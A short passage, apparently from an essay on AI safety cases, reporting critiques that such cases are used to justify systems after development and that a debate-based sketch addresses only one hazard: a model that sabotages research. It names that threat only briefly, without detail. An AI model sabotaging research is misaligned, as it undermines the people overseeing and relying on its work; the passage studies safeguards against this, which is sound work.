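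Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to the wider approach because work on AI alignment tends to use a safety case to justify a system after development. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers are supposed to use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly answers this objection, since it starts with the conditions of use and includes continued training after release. But it considers only one main hazard, a model that sabotages research, and a developer would still have to look for others.
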